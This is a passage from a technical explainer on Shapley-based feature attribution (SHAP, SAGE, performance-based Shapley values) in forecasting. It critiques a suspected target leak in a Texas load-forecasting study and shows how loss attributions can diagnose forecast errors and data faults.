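The features listed for the improved linear regression include the previous day's cooling and heating degree days, the temperature ratio, flags for extreme heat and cold, and terms multiplied by the hour, but not `load_spike_vs_mean`. This model's error fell by 12%, compared with 75% and 83% for the two tree models that had that feature.

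The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't a clean test. The researchers introduce the list with "these included", so it may be incomplete, and tree models may gain more than a linear one from the same additions.

A rough calculation supports the idea that the linear model lacked the spike feature. A linear regression can't multiply s by m, but it can multiply s by a fixed number close to the long-run average load, say 7,500 MW. In the example above, this gives 9,000 + 0.14998 × 7,501 ≈ 10,125 MW, which is 2.2% too low. The error shrinks when the 24-hour average is nearer 7,500 MW. A linear model with both columns would probably have had an error well below 4.74%.

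If so, the 12% is the best available estimate of how much the legitimate features helped, at least in a linear model. Even that gain can't be confidently credited to SHAP, because there was no control in which a forecaster chose features without seeing the explanations, and a load forecaster might well have tried degree days and heat flags anyway.

### An hour ahead or a year ahead?

Bhupatiraju and Ahn describe their models as forecasting load up to a year ahead, but the 24-hour average uses load up to one hour before the target hour. A planner forecasting next August wouldn't have that data. So even if the spike feature was harmless, the reported errors are for forecasts made one hour ahead.

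If the code did use the load from an hour earlier in the spike formula, that load could be calculated exactly from s and m. An hour-ahead model can legitimately use the earlier load, which is very useful because load changes little in an hour. Singh forecast the next hour's load in each ERCOT zone from the load one, two and 24 hours earlier, then added up the zones. Singh's best model had an error of 0.81%, almost the same as the Texas XGBoost model's 0.79%.

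The match doesn't show which load was in the formula. Singh's best result came from a generalized additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each input. That result is for the whole grid, where errors in different zones partly cancel. Singh's tree models did worse, with errors of up to 2.70% in the summer months. An error of 0.79% from a tree model on a single zone therefore looks rather too good for a genuine hour-ahead forecast, though the two studies differ in their features and data.

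The improved LightGBM model had an error of 0.79% in the 5% of hours with the highest load, lower than its error over the whole year. Dividing by a larger load makes the percentage error smaller, but peaks are usually hard to forecast.

Errors are much larger at longer horizons. *DemandCast* (2025) trained XGBoost on about six million hours of demand from regions around the world and reached an average error of 9.2% on held-out data from the most recent year. The error for Texas alone could be higher or lower, because some places are harder to forecast than others.

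In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) forecast a full year of hourly load for 24 European countries. Their best model for France had an average error of about 3.5 GW, compared with 0.95 GW for the French grid operator's day-ahead forecasts.

Weather is another obstacle at long horizons. The Texas study, like the Panama one, tested its models with recorded weather, which isn't available in advance. ERCOT's *Load Forecast* page calls running a forecasting model with actual weather a "backcast". A backcast separates the model's errors from those of the weather forecast, but it doesn't show how accurate a real forecast would have been. ERCOT's "mid-term" forecast uses current weather forecasts and reaches only 168 hours ahead.

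### Why SHAP ranked the spike feature near the top

SHAP measures how much a model relies on a feature, and a feature that gives away the answer deserves a lot of reliance. Take a model that has learned L = m + s(m + 1) perfectly, and explain its 10,350 MW forecast against a reference row with an average of 7,500 MW and no spike:

| Features known | Expected forecast (MW) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7,500 |
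| 24-hour average only | 9,000 |
| Spike only | 8,625 |
| Both | 10,350 |

Averaged over the two orders, the 24-hour average contributes about 1,610 MW and the spike feature about 1,240 MW, and 7,500 + 1,610 + 1,240 = 10,350. This breakdown describes the model correctly and looks sensible, since it seems to show that recent load was high and demand was rising unusually fast. But the waterfall plot doesn't show that one of the features uses future data.

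In the improved tree models, the spike feature rose to the top group and the calendar features fell in the ranking. Bhupatiraju and Ahn concluded that the XGBoost model "prioritized real-time signals over general trends". Leakage would produce the same change, because when two columns give the load almost exactly, the month adds almost nothing.

An unusually high score is often the first sign of a leak. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) examines a dataset for monitoring water quality and detecting cyberattacks. A random forest scored 0.9998 out of 1 when the rows were split at random and the labels were calculated from the input columns. After a switch to chronological splits and held-out attack types, no model classified attacks better than a rule that always answers "normal".

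*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether attributions can detect target leakage, using tables where the researchers knew which columns leaked. The attribution ranking was still informative when leaked columns were most common, and it took much less computation than removing the columns one at a time. But a legitimate feature can also rank first, so a high rank only identifies a column to check.

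### Did the correlated features earn their place?

Many of the Texas features are closely related, but Bhupatiraju and Ahn argue that they still carry distinct signals. The load 24 hours earlier captures the daily cycle, the 24-hour average smooths out noise, and the 24-hour maximum records the recent peak. Today's maximum temperature drives air conditioning use, while yesterday's average reflects the heat stored in buildings. They add that a tree model handles this overlap well because each split uses whichever column helps most at that point.

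Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the highly correlated features, but they don't say by how much or which features they removed. They suggest combining correlated features in future instead of dropping them, partly because the correlation may distort the SHAP ranking.

The finding may be right, since correlated lags often add information, but leakage could also explain it. The 24-hour average is strongly correlated with the other load features, so it is an obvious candidate for removal. Without it, the model can no longer calculate the exact load from the spike value. The test would have to be repeated without the spike feature before it could count as evidence for keeping correlated features.

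### Checks that would catch the leak

The cheapest check is to write down when each top-ranked feature becomes known. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing models in biomedical research, recommends fixing the moment of prediction, tracing where each variable comes from, and removing any that are unavailable at that moment. It lists implausibly good performance from one or a few features as the typical symptom of a leaked target. Applied to the Texas features, the check gives this table:

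| Feature | Latest value it needs | Longest horizon at which it is known |
|---|---|---|
| `load_spike_vs_mean`, as printed | Load in the target hour | None |
| `load_roll_mean_24` | Load 1 hour before | 1 hour |
| `load_lag_24` | Load 24 hours before | 24 hours |
| `load_lag_168` | Load 168 hours before | 168 hours |
| `tmax`, `CDD_x_hour` | Temperature on the target day | None, unless a weather forecast replaces the record |
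| `hour`, `dayofweek`, `month` | Calendar | Any |

A program can do the same job by cutting off the raw data at the moment of the forecast, rebuilding the features for the target hour, and comparing them with the row the model was given. Any feature that changes, or that the program can't calculate, used later data.

This also catches leaks in data cleaning that may not be visible in a formula. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), which predicts what will happen to meltwater lakes on ice sheets, lists three common ones: filling a gap from the values on both sides, smoothing with a window centred on the current day, and attaching a whole-season statistic to every day in the season. The Texas study did the first when it interpolated short gaps in the weather data, though the effect was probably tiny.

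Another quick check is whether a few columns can reproduce the target. The forecasting app in *4Cast Lab* (2026) warns the user when a single predictor does so, but it might miss the Texas leak because neither s nor m gives the load without the other. Training a small model on only the two or three top-ranked features would expose the leak. If two columns forecast a year of hourly load to within about 1%, there should be an explanation for that accuracy.

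A more direct test is an ablation that retrains the model without the spike feature and measures how much of the gain disappears. Bhupatiraju and Ahn did run ablations, but they used them to remove features that weren't helping, which wouldn't catch a leaked feature because leakage lowers the error. A very large rise in error after removing the spike feature would be the warning sign. If XGBoost's error went from 0.79% back to nearly 3%, the spike feature would account for almost the whole improvement.

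The last check is to rerun the comparison at the true horizon. For a forecast 168 hours ahead, `load_lag_168` can stay, but the 24-hour average has to end at the moment of the forecast, a week before the target hour, and archived weather forecasts have to replace the recorded temperatures. Weather forecasts aren't available a year ahead, so Zimmermann and Ziel used typical seasonal temperatures, which alone improved accuracy by about 20% in France and 5% in Germany. The models with the original and enlarged feature sets both need retraining under these limits, since the baseline's 24-hour lag is also unavailable beyond a day. The difference between their errors would show how much the new features help a real mid-term forecast.

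## Does a feature that moves the forecast also make it more accurate?

The spike feature in the Texas study ranked high because the model relied on it. A feature that leaks nothing can also rank high while making the forecasts worse. To find out whether a feature helps, an analyst can apply the Shapley calculation to the forecast's error. The result is called a loss attribution, where "loss" means a measure of error.

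### Splitting an error between features

The Shapley formula needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the features. For a loss attribution, v(S) is minus the squared error the model makes when it knows only the features in S:

$$v(S) = -(y - f_S)^2$$

Here y is the actual outcome and f_S is the expected forecast given only the features in S. Because of the minus sign, a positive attribution means the feature reduced the error.

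In the earlier load example, the model forecast 1,180 MW from temperature and yesterday's load. The table shows the squared errors if the actual load is 1,300 MW or 1,050 MW.

| Features known | Expected forecast (MW) | Squared error if load is 1,300 | Squared error if load is 1,050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 90,000 | 2,500 |
| Temperature only | 1,060 | 57,600 | 100 |
| Yesterday's load only | 1,080 | 48,400 | 900 |
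| Both | 1,180 | 14,400 | 16,900 |

If the load is 1,300 MW, adding temperature lowers the squared error by 32,400 if it is added first and by 34,000 if it is added second, so its average contribution is a reduction of 33,200. The average for yesterday's load is 42,400. The two add up to 75,600, the total drop in squared error from 90,000 to 14,400.

If the load is 1,050 MW, temperature still helps when it comes first, because it moves the forecast from 1,000 to 1,060 MW and cuts the squared error by 2,400. When it comes second, the forecast is already too high and temperature raises it further, which adds 16,000 to the squared error. Temperature's average error reduction over the two orders is therefore −6,800, and the average for yesterday's load is −7,600. Negative values mean that the feature increased the error. The forecast breakdown is the same for both outcomes, with 80 MW from temperature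 and 100 MW from yesterday's load.

A feature's share of the forecast determines how much its loss attribution changes with the actual load. Expanding the square in v(S) gives temperature a loss attribution of 160y − 174,800, where y is the actual load in megawatts and 160 is twice temperature's 80 MW share of the forecast. Each extra megawatt of load therefore adds 160 to the loss attribution. For this forecast, whether the attribution is positive depends only on the actual load, which must exceed 1,092.5 MW.

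The calculation can be done only after the outcome is known, so *TempShap*, which scores each lag at each horizon this way, calls it retrospective.

### SAGE, the global version

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced a global ranking of features called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). A feature's SAGE value is its average loss attribution over a dataset. The SAGE values add up to the average loss from always forecasting the mean, minus the model's average loss. If the two outcomes in the load example were equally common, temperature would have a SAGE value of 13,200 and yesterday's load 17,400.

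SAGE keeps the signs of a feature's contributions when it averages them, so a feature that makes the forecast less accurate can have a negative value. Suppose an overfitted model has learned to add or subtract 50 MW according to a column of random noise. The column's mean absolute SHAP value is 50 MW, which might put it near the top of the ranking. But its SAGE value is −2,500 MW², because these random adjustments add 50² to the expected squared error.

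SAGE can also rank helpful features differently from mean absolute SHAP. In the first section's load model, the mean absolute SHAP value was 8 MW for the holiday flag and 20 MW for the weekday feature. If the model has both effects right and the features are independent, each feature's SAGE value is the average of its squared attributions, which is about 600 for the holiday flag and 400 for the weekday. Squaring gives more weight to the ten holidays, when the flag prevents errors of about 150 MW, so the average is less likely to hide a rarely used feature.

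SAGE also avoids ablation's problem with near-copies. Suppose two identical temperature columns together reduce the squared error by 10,000. Ablation gives each column a score of zero. Testing each column alone gives each one the full 10,000. SAGE accounts for every subset of features and gives each column 5,000.

The SAGE algorithm estimates the values by sampling. It repeatedly draws a row of data and a random order of the features, reveals the features in that order, and records how much the loss changes at each step. The variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so the algorithm can attach a confidence interval to each value. It can stop once the largest standard deviation of the estimates is below, say, 1% of the range of the values. The intervals account for sampling error but not for a test period that was too short or unusual.

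If the model is the best possible one for the data and missing features are filled in with values that are plausible given the known ones, no SAGE value for squared error can be negative. A clearly negative value therefore suggests a problem with the model, the data or the way features are filled in. Covert and colleagues also showed that when a model does unexpectedly badly, SAGE can help identify corrupted features.

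### Scoring a model that is refitted over time

SAGE scores one fitted model, but forecasters often refit theirs as new data arrive, so a year of monthly forecasts may come from twelve different models. *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) introduces the performance-based Shapley value (PBSV) for this situation. For each forecast, PBSV takes the model in use at the time and computes what it would have forecast from different subsets of the predictors. It then measures the loss of those forecasts over the out-of-sample period and splits that loss among the predictors.

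The PBSVs and the loss when no predictor is known add up exactly to the out-of-sample loss. Because a PBSV is an amount of loss, a negative value means the predictor made the forecasts more accurate. SAGE uses the opposite sign convention.

The analyst can choose any loss function, including one that reflects how the forecasts will be used. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) splits the performance of investment portfolios built from return forecasts among the model's features. A grid operator could use the cost of buying reserve power, which may be much higher when a forecast is too low than when it is too high.

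The documentation for the researchers' software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives a simulated example in which the outcome is the sum of three independent predictors plus random noise, so all three belong in the model. A linear regression trains on the first 100 days, forecasts the next day, adds that day to its training data, and repeats this until it has made 400 forecasts. The table breaks down the root mean square error of those forecasts.

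| Period | Error with no predictors | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | Error with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 days | 2.106 | −0.414 | −0.386 | −0.371 | 0.935 |
| First ten days | 1.405 | −0.155 | −0.324 | +0.317 | 1.243 |

The true effect of x₂ was as large as that of the other two, but x₂ made the forecasts worse in the first ten days because the noise happened to run opposite to its effect.

A forecast can be almost perfect while one of its predictors gets a bad score. On the third day, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) missed the outcome by only about 0.06. Yet x₁ added 1.66 to the squared error, because it raised the forecast on a day when the outcome was well below average. Raising it was probably correct, since x₁ does raise the outcome, but the other two predictors lowered the forecast by more. So even ten days of bad scores are not a reason to drop a feature.

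Borup and colleagues also propose a model accordance score, which compares the ranking of predictors by how much they move the forecasts with their ranking by PBSV, taking the sign into account. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely. In the simulated example, both rankings over the 400 days are x₀, x₁, x₂, and every predictor reduces the error. Three predictors have six possible orders and eight combinations of signs, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 48, or about 2.1%, which agrees with the p-value of 0.0208 in the documentation.

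The accordance score is useful alongside the forecast error. If a model forecasts well and has a high score, its accuracy probably comes from relationships it learned in training. If it forecasts well but has a low score, the predictors it relies on most are not the ones that made it accurate, and its success may not last.

### Why importance in training may not carry over

Borup and colleagues applied their metrics to machine-learning forecasts of US inflation that used a large number of predictors. In-sample importance, which measures how much each predictor moves the model's output on its training data, differed in important ways from the performance-based Shapley values (PBSVs), which measure how much each predictor contributes to out-of-sample accuracy. The researchers then ran simulations to examine possible causes, including overfitting, structural breaks (lasting changes in how a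 predictor relates to the outcome) and changes in how much the predictors vary.

A linear model with independent features shows how each of these causes works. Let w be the coefficient the model learned for a feature, β the feature's true effect in the test period, and σ² its variance in that period. Then its average loss attribution, signed as in SAGE, is

$$\sigma^2\, w\,(2\beta - w)$$

A feature makes forecasts more accurate as long as its coefficient has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. If the coefficient is larger than that, the model overreacts so much that the forecasts would be more accurate without the feature. Suppose the coefficient w is 8 MW per degree and the feature's standard deviation in training was 5 degrees, so it typically moved the training forecasts by 40 MW.

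| Test period | True effect (MW per degree) | Standard deviation (degrees) | Average loss attribution (MW²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 8 | 5 | +1,600 |
| Overfitting: the feature is noise | 0 | 5 | −1,600 |
| Structural break: the effect shrinks | 3 | 5 | −400 |
| The feature varies twice as much | 8 | 10 | +6,400 |

In-sample importance is the same in all four cases. Measuring the feature's influence on the test data would show the greater variation in the last row, where the typical movement doubles to 80 MW. It would not show the overfitting or the structural break, because the feature still moves the test forecasts by 40 MW in both cases.

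### Inflation forecasts with the data available at the time

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, compared in-sample and out-of-sample feature importance for forecasts of US consumer price (CPI) inflation. They also examined a problem specific to economic data. Statistical agencies revise their figures for months or years after publishing them, so a model trained on today's version uses information that nobody had at the time of the forecast.

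The researchers used ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of past data releases, to reconstruct the data available in each month. They then trained the same eight models on this real-time data and on the fully revised data, refitting them every month. The nine inputs included recent CPI inflation, payroll growth, and PCE inflation.

For a random forest forecasting three months ahead, they calculated mean absolute SHAP values in two ways. The in-sample version fits one forest to the whole period and explains it on the same data. The out-of-sample version explains each monthly forecast with the forest that produced it, then averages over the 208 forecasts from 2007 to 2026. These are the results for five of the inputs, in percentage points of inflation:

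| Feature | Real-time, in-sample | Real-time, out-of-sample | Revised, in-sample | Revised, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current CPI inflation | 0.761 | 0.834 | 0.331 | 0.223 |
| PCE inflation | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.546 | 0.778 |
| Payroll growth | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.600 | 0.214 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.072 |
| GDP growth | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.117 |

On real-time data, payroll growth was about half as important out-of-sample as in-sample, while unemployment was four times as important. Some of this difference may be due to overfitting, as Agyekum and Obese suggest. But the in-sample forest was trained on the whole period, including the pandemic, while the out-of-sample importances are averaged over forests trained on as little as five years of data. Because the importances come from different models, they would differ even without overfitting.

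PCE inflation was the most important feature on revised data but ranked sixth on real-time data, a twenty-fold difference in importance. But the forecasts were almost equally accurate. Their root mean square error was 0.896 points on revised data and 0.917 on real-time data, and the difference was not statistically significant. CPI and PCE inflation usually move together, so a random forest can rely on either one.

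Agyekum and Obese conclude that the reliance on PCE is largely an artifact of hindsight, because the first published PCE figures predict the final ones poorly. This explanation is uncertain because their data show revisions to annual PCE inflation of up to 11 percentage points, and a 15-point revision to annual GDP growth at the time of a 2023 update to the national accounts, far larger than real revisions. Both series periodically change their base year, and dividing a level published after such a change by one published before it gives a false growth rate. CPI and payrolls had no such change in this period, and their revisions in the study are small. If the same growth rates went into the models, the real-time forest may have ignored PCE inflation because the column was full of errors.

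The out-of-sample SHAP values also don't show whether any of these inputs made the forecasts more accurate. They measure influence on forecasts for new data, which is an improvement on in-sample values, but they still don't use the outcomes. Neither forest beat the simplest benchmark, a forecast that inflation will stay where it is, which had an error of about 0.81 points. On revised data, PCE inflation was therefore the leading input to a model that was no more accurate than this benchmark. Only gradient boosting clearly outperformed the benchmark, at six and twelve months ahead, but Agyekum and Obese did not explain that model because of the computation involved.

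Their accuracy results do contain a rough test of whether extra features help. One linear regression used only current inflation and the gap between unemployment and its five-year average. Another used those two inputs plus the other seven. These are their errors at twelve months ahead, in percentage points:

| Inputs | Revised data | Real-time data |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.938 | 1.936 |
| All nine | 1.776 | 2.170 |

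The seven extra features cut the error by 8% on revised data and raised it by 12% on real-time data. The 12% increase was not statistically significant, since about 200 overlapping forecasts don't provide much evidence, and any base-year errors would have contributed to it. Still, a forecaster who tested only on revised data would have kept all nine features.

### Acting on a loss score

For feature work, it makes sense to rank features by their contribution to out-of-sample loss and to use the ordinary SHAP ranking to describe the model. The models should be refitted on the same schedule as in real use, with the input values available at the time. Because the loss ranking uses outcomes from the out-of-sample period, the final test should use a later period.

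Features with persistently negative scores are the first candidates for removal. The scores need to be negative persistently because even a useful feature can score negatively over ten days, as the simulated example showed. One approach is to calculate the scores separately for each month or season and look for features that raise the error in most of them. *iSAGE* (2023) updates SAGE values continuously as data arrive, so they can be tracked over time.

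A feature with a negative score can still contain useful information, so retraining the model may be better than removing the feature. In the structural break above, the feature scored −400 because the model used a coefficient of 8 after the true effect had shrunk to 3. Dropping the feature would raise the score to zero, but retraining on recent data, so that the coefficient fell to 3, would raise it to +225.

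A positive score doesn't prove that the model needs a feature, either. Each of the two identical temperature columns scored 5,000, but dropping one wouldn't increase the error. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that SAGE can even credit features the model doesn't use, because they correlate with ones it does. As a result, most features tend to get some credit, and the list of "important" ones can become too long to be useful. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) applies a similar loss-based score to the lags of a single series, where neighbouring lags are often strongly correlated.

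These problems arise because a loss attribution scores the fitted model. Covert and colleagues distinguish between how well a particular model predicts with a set of features and how well the best possible model could predict with the same set. Whether to drop a feature depends on the second, because the remaining coefficients or trees will change when the model trains without it. Sarpong and Commey also treat feature selection as separate from scoring, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley conditions don't guarantee a good subset.

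Retraining without a feature directly tests whether it makes the forecast more accurate, but doing this for every feature takes many training runs. Testing the Zurich model's 72 features one at a time, with ten runs each to average out random variation, would take 720 runs. If a loss ranking identifies five suspect features, testing only those takes 50 runs, plus ten for the model with all its features.

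## Can an explanation show why a forecast was wrong?

When a forecast misses badly, its breakdown shows which inputs pushed it the wrong way. In the Texas study, the month feature pulled forecasts for freezing mornings down towards the load of an ordinary January. But the amounts in a breakdown add up to the forecast, not the outcome, so the error doesn't appear in the plot.

An input that pushed the forecast away from actual demand isn't necessarily the cause of the error. Suppose demand on a cold public holiday is lower than forecast. The low temperature correctly raised the forecast, because cold does raise demand. The forecast was too high because the model had no holiday flag. The breakdown doesn't show this missing input, just as it didn't show the new data centre in the earlier example.

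A breakdown of a forecast can't reveal a shock that no input recorded. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) describes a grocery chain whose forecasts in early 2020 missed the demand for toilet paper by orders of magnitude, while the system reported no fault. A breakdown of one of those forecasts would probably have shown normal recent sales and a normal weekday adding their usual amounts.

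To investigate a forecast error further, a forecaster can compare the bad day with good ones, split that day's error among the features, fit a second model to the errors, or track each feature's effect on the error over time.

### Comparing a bad day with good ones

The forecaster compares the bad day with days that the model forecast well and that looked similar beforehand, such as January weekdays with a similar temperature forecast. The forecaster computes every breakdown against the same reference data, averages each feature's amounts over the good days, and subtracts these averages from the bad day's amounts. The base value cancels, so the differences add up to the gap between the bad forecast and the average of the good forecasts.

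Suppose a model forecast 9,600 MW for a Tuesday when the load turned out to be 9,000 MW.

| | Bad day (MW) | Average good day (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Temperature | +700 | +650 | +50 |
| Load 24 hours earlier | +600 | +150 | +450 |
| Load 168 hours earlier | +250 | +220 | +30 |
| Calendar | +50 | +30 | +20 |
| Forecast | 9,600 | 9,050 | +550 |

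Looking only at the day with the bad forecast, temperature seems the most likely cause of the error. Comparing that day with others points instead to the previous day's load, which must have been unusually high, perhaps because a factory ran a one-off test or a meter counted something twice.

The result depends on how the forecaster picks the good days. If those days also had to match the bad day on the previous day's load, the 450 MW would disappear from the last column. It also helps to look for days when the previous day's load added 600 MW and the forecast was still accurate. If there are many, something else made the bad day different.

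*Identifying Lightning Processes in ERA5 Soundings with Deep Learning* (2022) compares the cases its neural network got right with those it got wrong. The network tended to give false alarms when clouds held a lot of ice and snow, and to miss lightning when they held less than in the cases it got right. This suggests the network relies on cloud ice as a sign of lightning and fails on the exceptions.

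A shift in attributions is easy to misread, though. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) deliberately degraded the weather forecasts fed into solar power models, so the source of the errors was known. In a representative case, the forecast clearness index, which measures how much sunlight gets through the atmosphere, lost about 41 percentage points of its share of the attribution. Past power output and other inputs that the weather errors affected little or not at all gained share. Blaming the features whose attributions grew would therefore have missed the cause.

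Alam and colleagues' system makes roughly that inference. It subtracts each feature's average SHAP value before a change in the data from its average afterwards, and treats a large positive difference as a sign that the feature is driving the error. But SHAP values measure how much each feature contributes to the forecast, not to its error. If demand has surged and the forecasts are too low, a feature that now adds more to the forecast is reducing the error.

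The researchers could have tested the diagnosis, because they created the changes by altering the sales records of a random 20% of products in Walmart data. In one scenario, they cut sales by 20% to imitate a recession. No feature records a recession, so the comparison would mostly pick out lagged sales. They report that the system detected 97.8% of the changes, in 4.2 days on average, but not how often it identified the right cause. Retraining brought the error back down from 19.2% to 5.7% of sales, but this isn't evidence for the SHAP diagnosis, because the published rule chooses which models to retrain by how much accuracy they have lost.

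### Splitting the day's error between the features

For a single day and a model without interactions, the previous section's loss attribution has a simple form:

$$\ell_j = 2\,\phi_j\left(y - \frac{\phi_0 + F}{2}\right)$$

Here ℓⱼ is feature j's loss attribution, φⱼ and φ₀ come from the ordinary breakdown, y is the actual load and F is the forecast. The fraction is the midpoint between the base value and the forecast. The midpoint appears because each of the other features comes before j in half of the possible orders, so on average feature j moves the expected forecast from φⱼ/2 below the midpoint to φⱼ/2 above it.

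The bracket is the same for every feature, so one day's loss attributions are the breakdown multiplied by a single number. In the example above, the midpoint is 8,800 MW and the actual load was 9,000 MW, so the bracket is +200. Every feature that raised the forecast therefore gets a positive score, meaning that it reduced the error. The previous day's load gets one of the largest scores, +240,000 MW², even though it spoiled the forecast that day. The scores are positive because the forecast of 9,600 MW is closer to the actual load than the base value of 8,000 MW, but they don't show why the forecast was still 600 MW too high.

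Using the good days as the reference data fixes this. The base value becomes 9,050 MW, the midpoint 9,325 MW and the bracket −325. The previous day's load now contributes 450 MW to the forecast and scores −292,500, while temperature scores −32,500. For a single day, the choice of reference data matters more than whether we explain the forecast or the loss. Splitting the loss among the features adds more over many bad hours, because the bracket changes from hour to hour and the features' scores become easier to tell apart.

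Weather centres use a related method, called forecast sensitivity-based observation impact, to divide forecast error among the observations that set a forecast's starting point. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes how the method works backwards from the error through the model to estimate how much each observation changed the error. Negative values mean that an observation reduced the error. Centres also run the equivalent of ablations, withholding some observations and rerunning the forecast.

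It can also help to find out where an error arose before asking which feature was responsible. A utility's load is the sum of the loads at its buses, the points where its lines connect, so its error is the sum of the bus errors and no Shapley calculation is needed to divide it among them. In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), most buses had errors in the same direction during the utility's worst hours. Large errors at two of the buses were especially likely to contribute directly to a large total error. Another bus also contributed a lot, but it was hard to forecast at all times, so a large error there didn't reliably mean a bad hour for the utility. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a good total forecast can hide bad local ones. This happened around noon one Friday, when the utility's error fell while the sum of the absolute bus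 errors rose.

### Fitting a second model to the errors

A forecaster with a long record of errors can train another model to predict them and then explain that model:

1. Collect out-of-sample errors. Errors on the training data are usually smaller and may follow different patterns.
2. Choose what to predict. The signed error reveals bias, and the absolute error reveals when forecasts are unreliable. If a model is 100 MW too high on half of all Mondays and 100 MW too low on the other half, only the absolute error will show a problem with Mondays.
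3. Train the second model on the original features and on anything else that might matter, such as a log of power cuts.
4. Test it on later errors. If it predicts them no better than their average does, there is nothing to explain.
5. Compute SHAP values for the second model. They split a predicted error, in megawatts, among its inputs.

Step 3 can expose a missing driver. The second model is only for diagnosis, so its inputs can include facts learned after the forecast was made, such as the error in the temperature forecast.

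Silva, Hardin and Keller (2022), in *Using an Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Characterize Earth System Model Errors*, studied lightning errors in GEOS, a NASA model that simulates the atmosphere and other parts of the Earth system. They used XGBoost classifiers to predict when GEOS would be wrong about whether lightning occurred, and explained the classifiers with SHAP. The classifiers predicted the errors effectively, and the errors were strongly related to convection, the rising of warm air that builds thunderstorms, and to characteristics of the land surface.

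This gives the developers a part of GEOS to examine. Convection happens on scales too small for a model's grid, so weather models approximate it, and inaccuracies in the approximation bias their output (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*). But lightning occurs in thunderstorms, and a model is unlikely to be wrong about lightning under a clear sky, so convection would help predict the errors even if GEOS represented it very well. One could separate the two explanations by training the error model only on stormy cases and checking whether convection still helps predict the errors.

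All of this requires outcomes, which a forecaster predicting a year ahead won't have for a year. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes using the model's uncertainty estimates instead. The researchers shift the test data by five standard deviations, estimate how uncertain the model is on the shifted rows, fit a second model to those estimates, and compute its Shapley values. The features with the largest values are the suspected causes of error. This works only if uncertainty rises when accuracy falls. A model's estimated uncertainty can stay low when its forecasts are wrong, particularly when the inputs look normal and only their relationship with the outcome has changed.

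### Tracking each feature's effect on the error over time

Tracking loss attributions over time can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the total error. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a model that forecasts how long a patient will spend in the operating room, which hospitals need for scheduling. Their data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016. The 2,185 features, all available before surgery, included diagnosis codes, the type and location of the procedure, and words from free-text notes. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three to simulate deployment.

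For each procedure, they split the model's squared error among the features and plotted each feature's amount over time. A negative value in these plots means the feature reduced the error, the opposite of the convention in the previous section.

Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, a typical mistake when someone changes the code that prepares a model's inputs. The swap was not visible in the total error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. But in the plot for the room 6 feature, the values shifted clearly from negative to positive at the swap.

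A rough calculation shows why the swap didn't stand out in the total error. Suppose the two rooms handle 4% of procedures and the swap raises their squared error by a quarter. The total then rises by 1%, but even if the individual errors follow a normal distribution, an average of 1,000 squared errors varies by about √(2/1,000), or 4.5%, by chance. The room 6 feature barely affects the forecasts for other rooms, so their errors add little noise to its plot. Monitoring the inputs could also fail to reveal the swap, since swapping two equally busy rooms leaves the share of procedures in each room unchanged.

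The plots also revealed two problems the researchers hadn't known about. The error due to the general anaesthesia feature spiked shortly after the simulated deployment began. When the researchers went back to the hospital system, they found that the anaesthesia type was blank for a group of procedures at one hospital. The records software normally filled in "general anesthesia" when staff completed a particular note, but a temporary configuration fault had broken the link, and data cleaning hadn't caught the problem.

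The other problem was gradual. One feature marks patients having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors treat by scarring tissue around the veins that enter the heart from the lungs. The feature reduced the error at first, but it became less and less useful, and by the end of the three years it was increasing the error. By then, ablations took much less time than in the year of the training data, because doctors had begun using a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue, the older catheters that burn it had gained force sensors, and specialist technologists had shortened the preparation.

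The researchers compared ablations among the first 30,000 procedures of the test period with those among the last 60,000 and found a difference with a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. That rules out chance as an explanation for the trend but doesn't identify the cause. The explanations involving catheters and staffing came from asking the hospital.

The room swap is strong evidence that the method can find a fault that doesn't show in the total error, because the researchers already knew what the fault was. It is less clear how well the method would work as an alarm. With 2,185 features, a weekly check with a 1% false-alarm rate per feature would raise about 22 false alarms a week. Lundberg and colleagues show three plots and don't report how many others changed when nothing was wrong. It helps that every plot is in units of the model's loss, so a forecaster can start with the features that reduce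 accuracy most.

### Rerunning the forecast with different inputs

A forecaster can also change an input and run the model again. If a load forecast was 500 MW too high, and rerunning the model with the recorded temperatures gives a forecast 100 MW too high, the error in the temperature forecast accounts for 400 MW of the original error.

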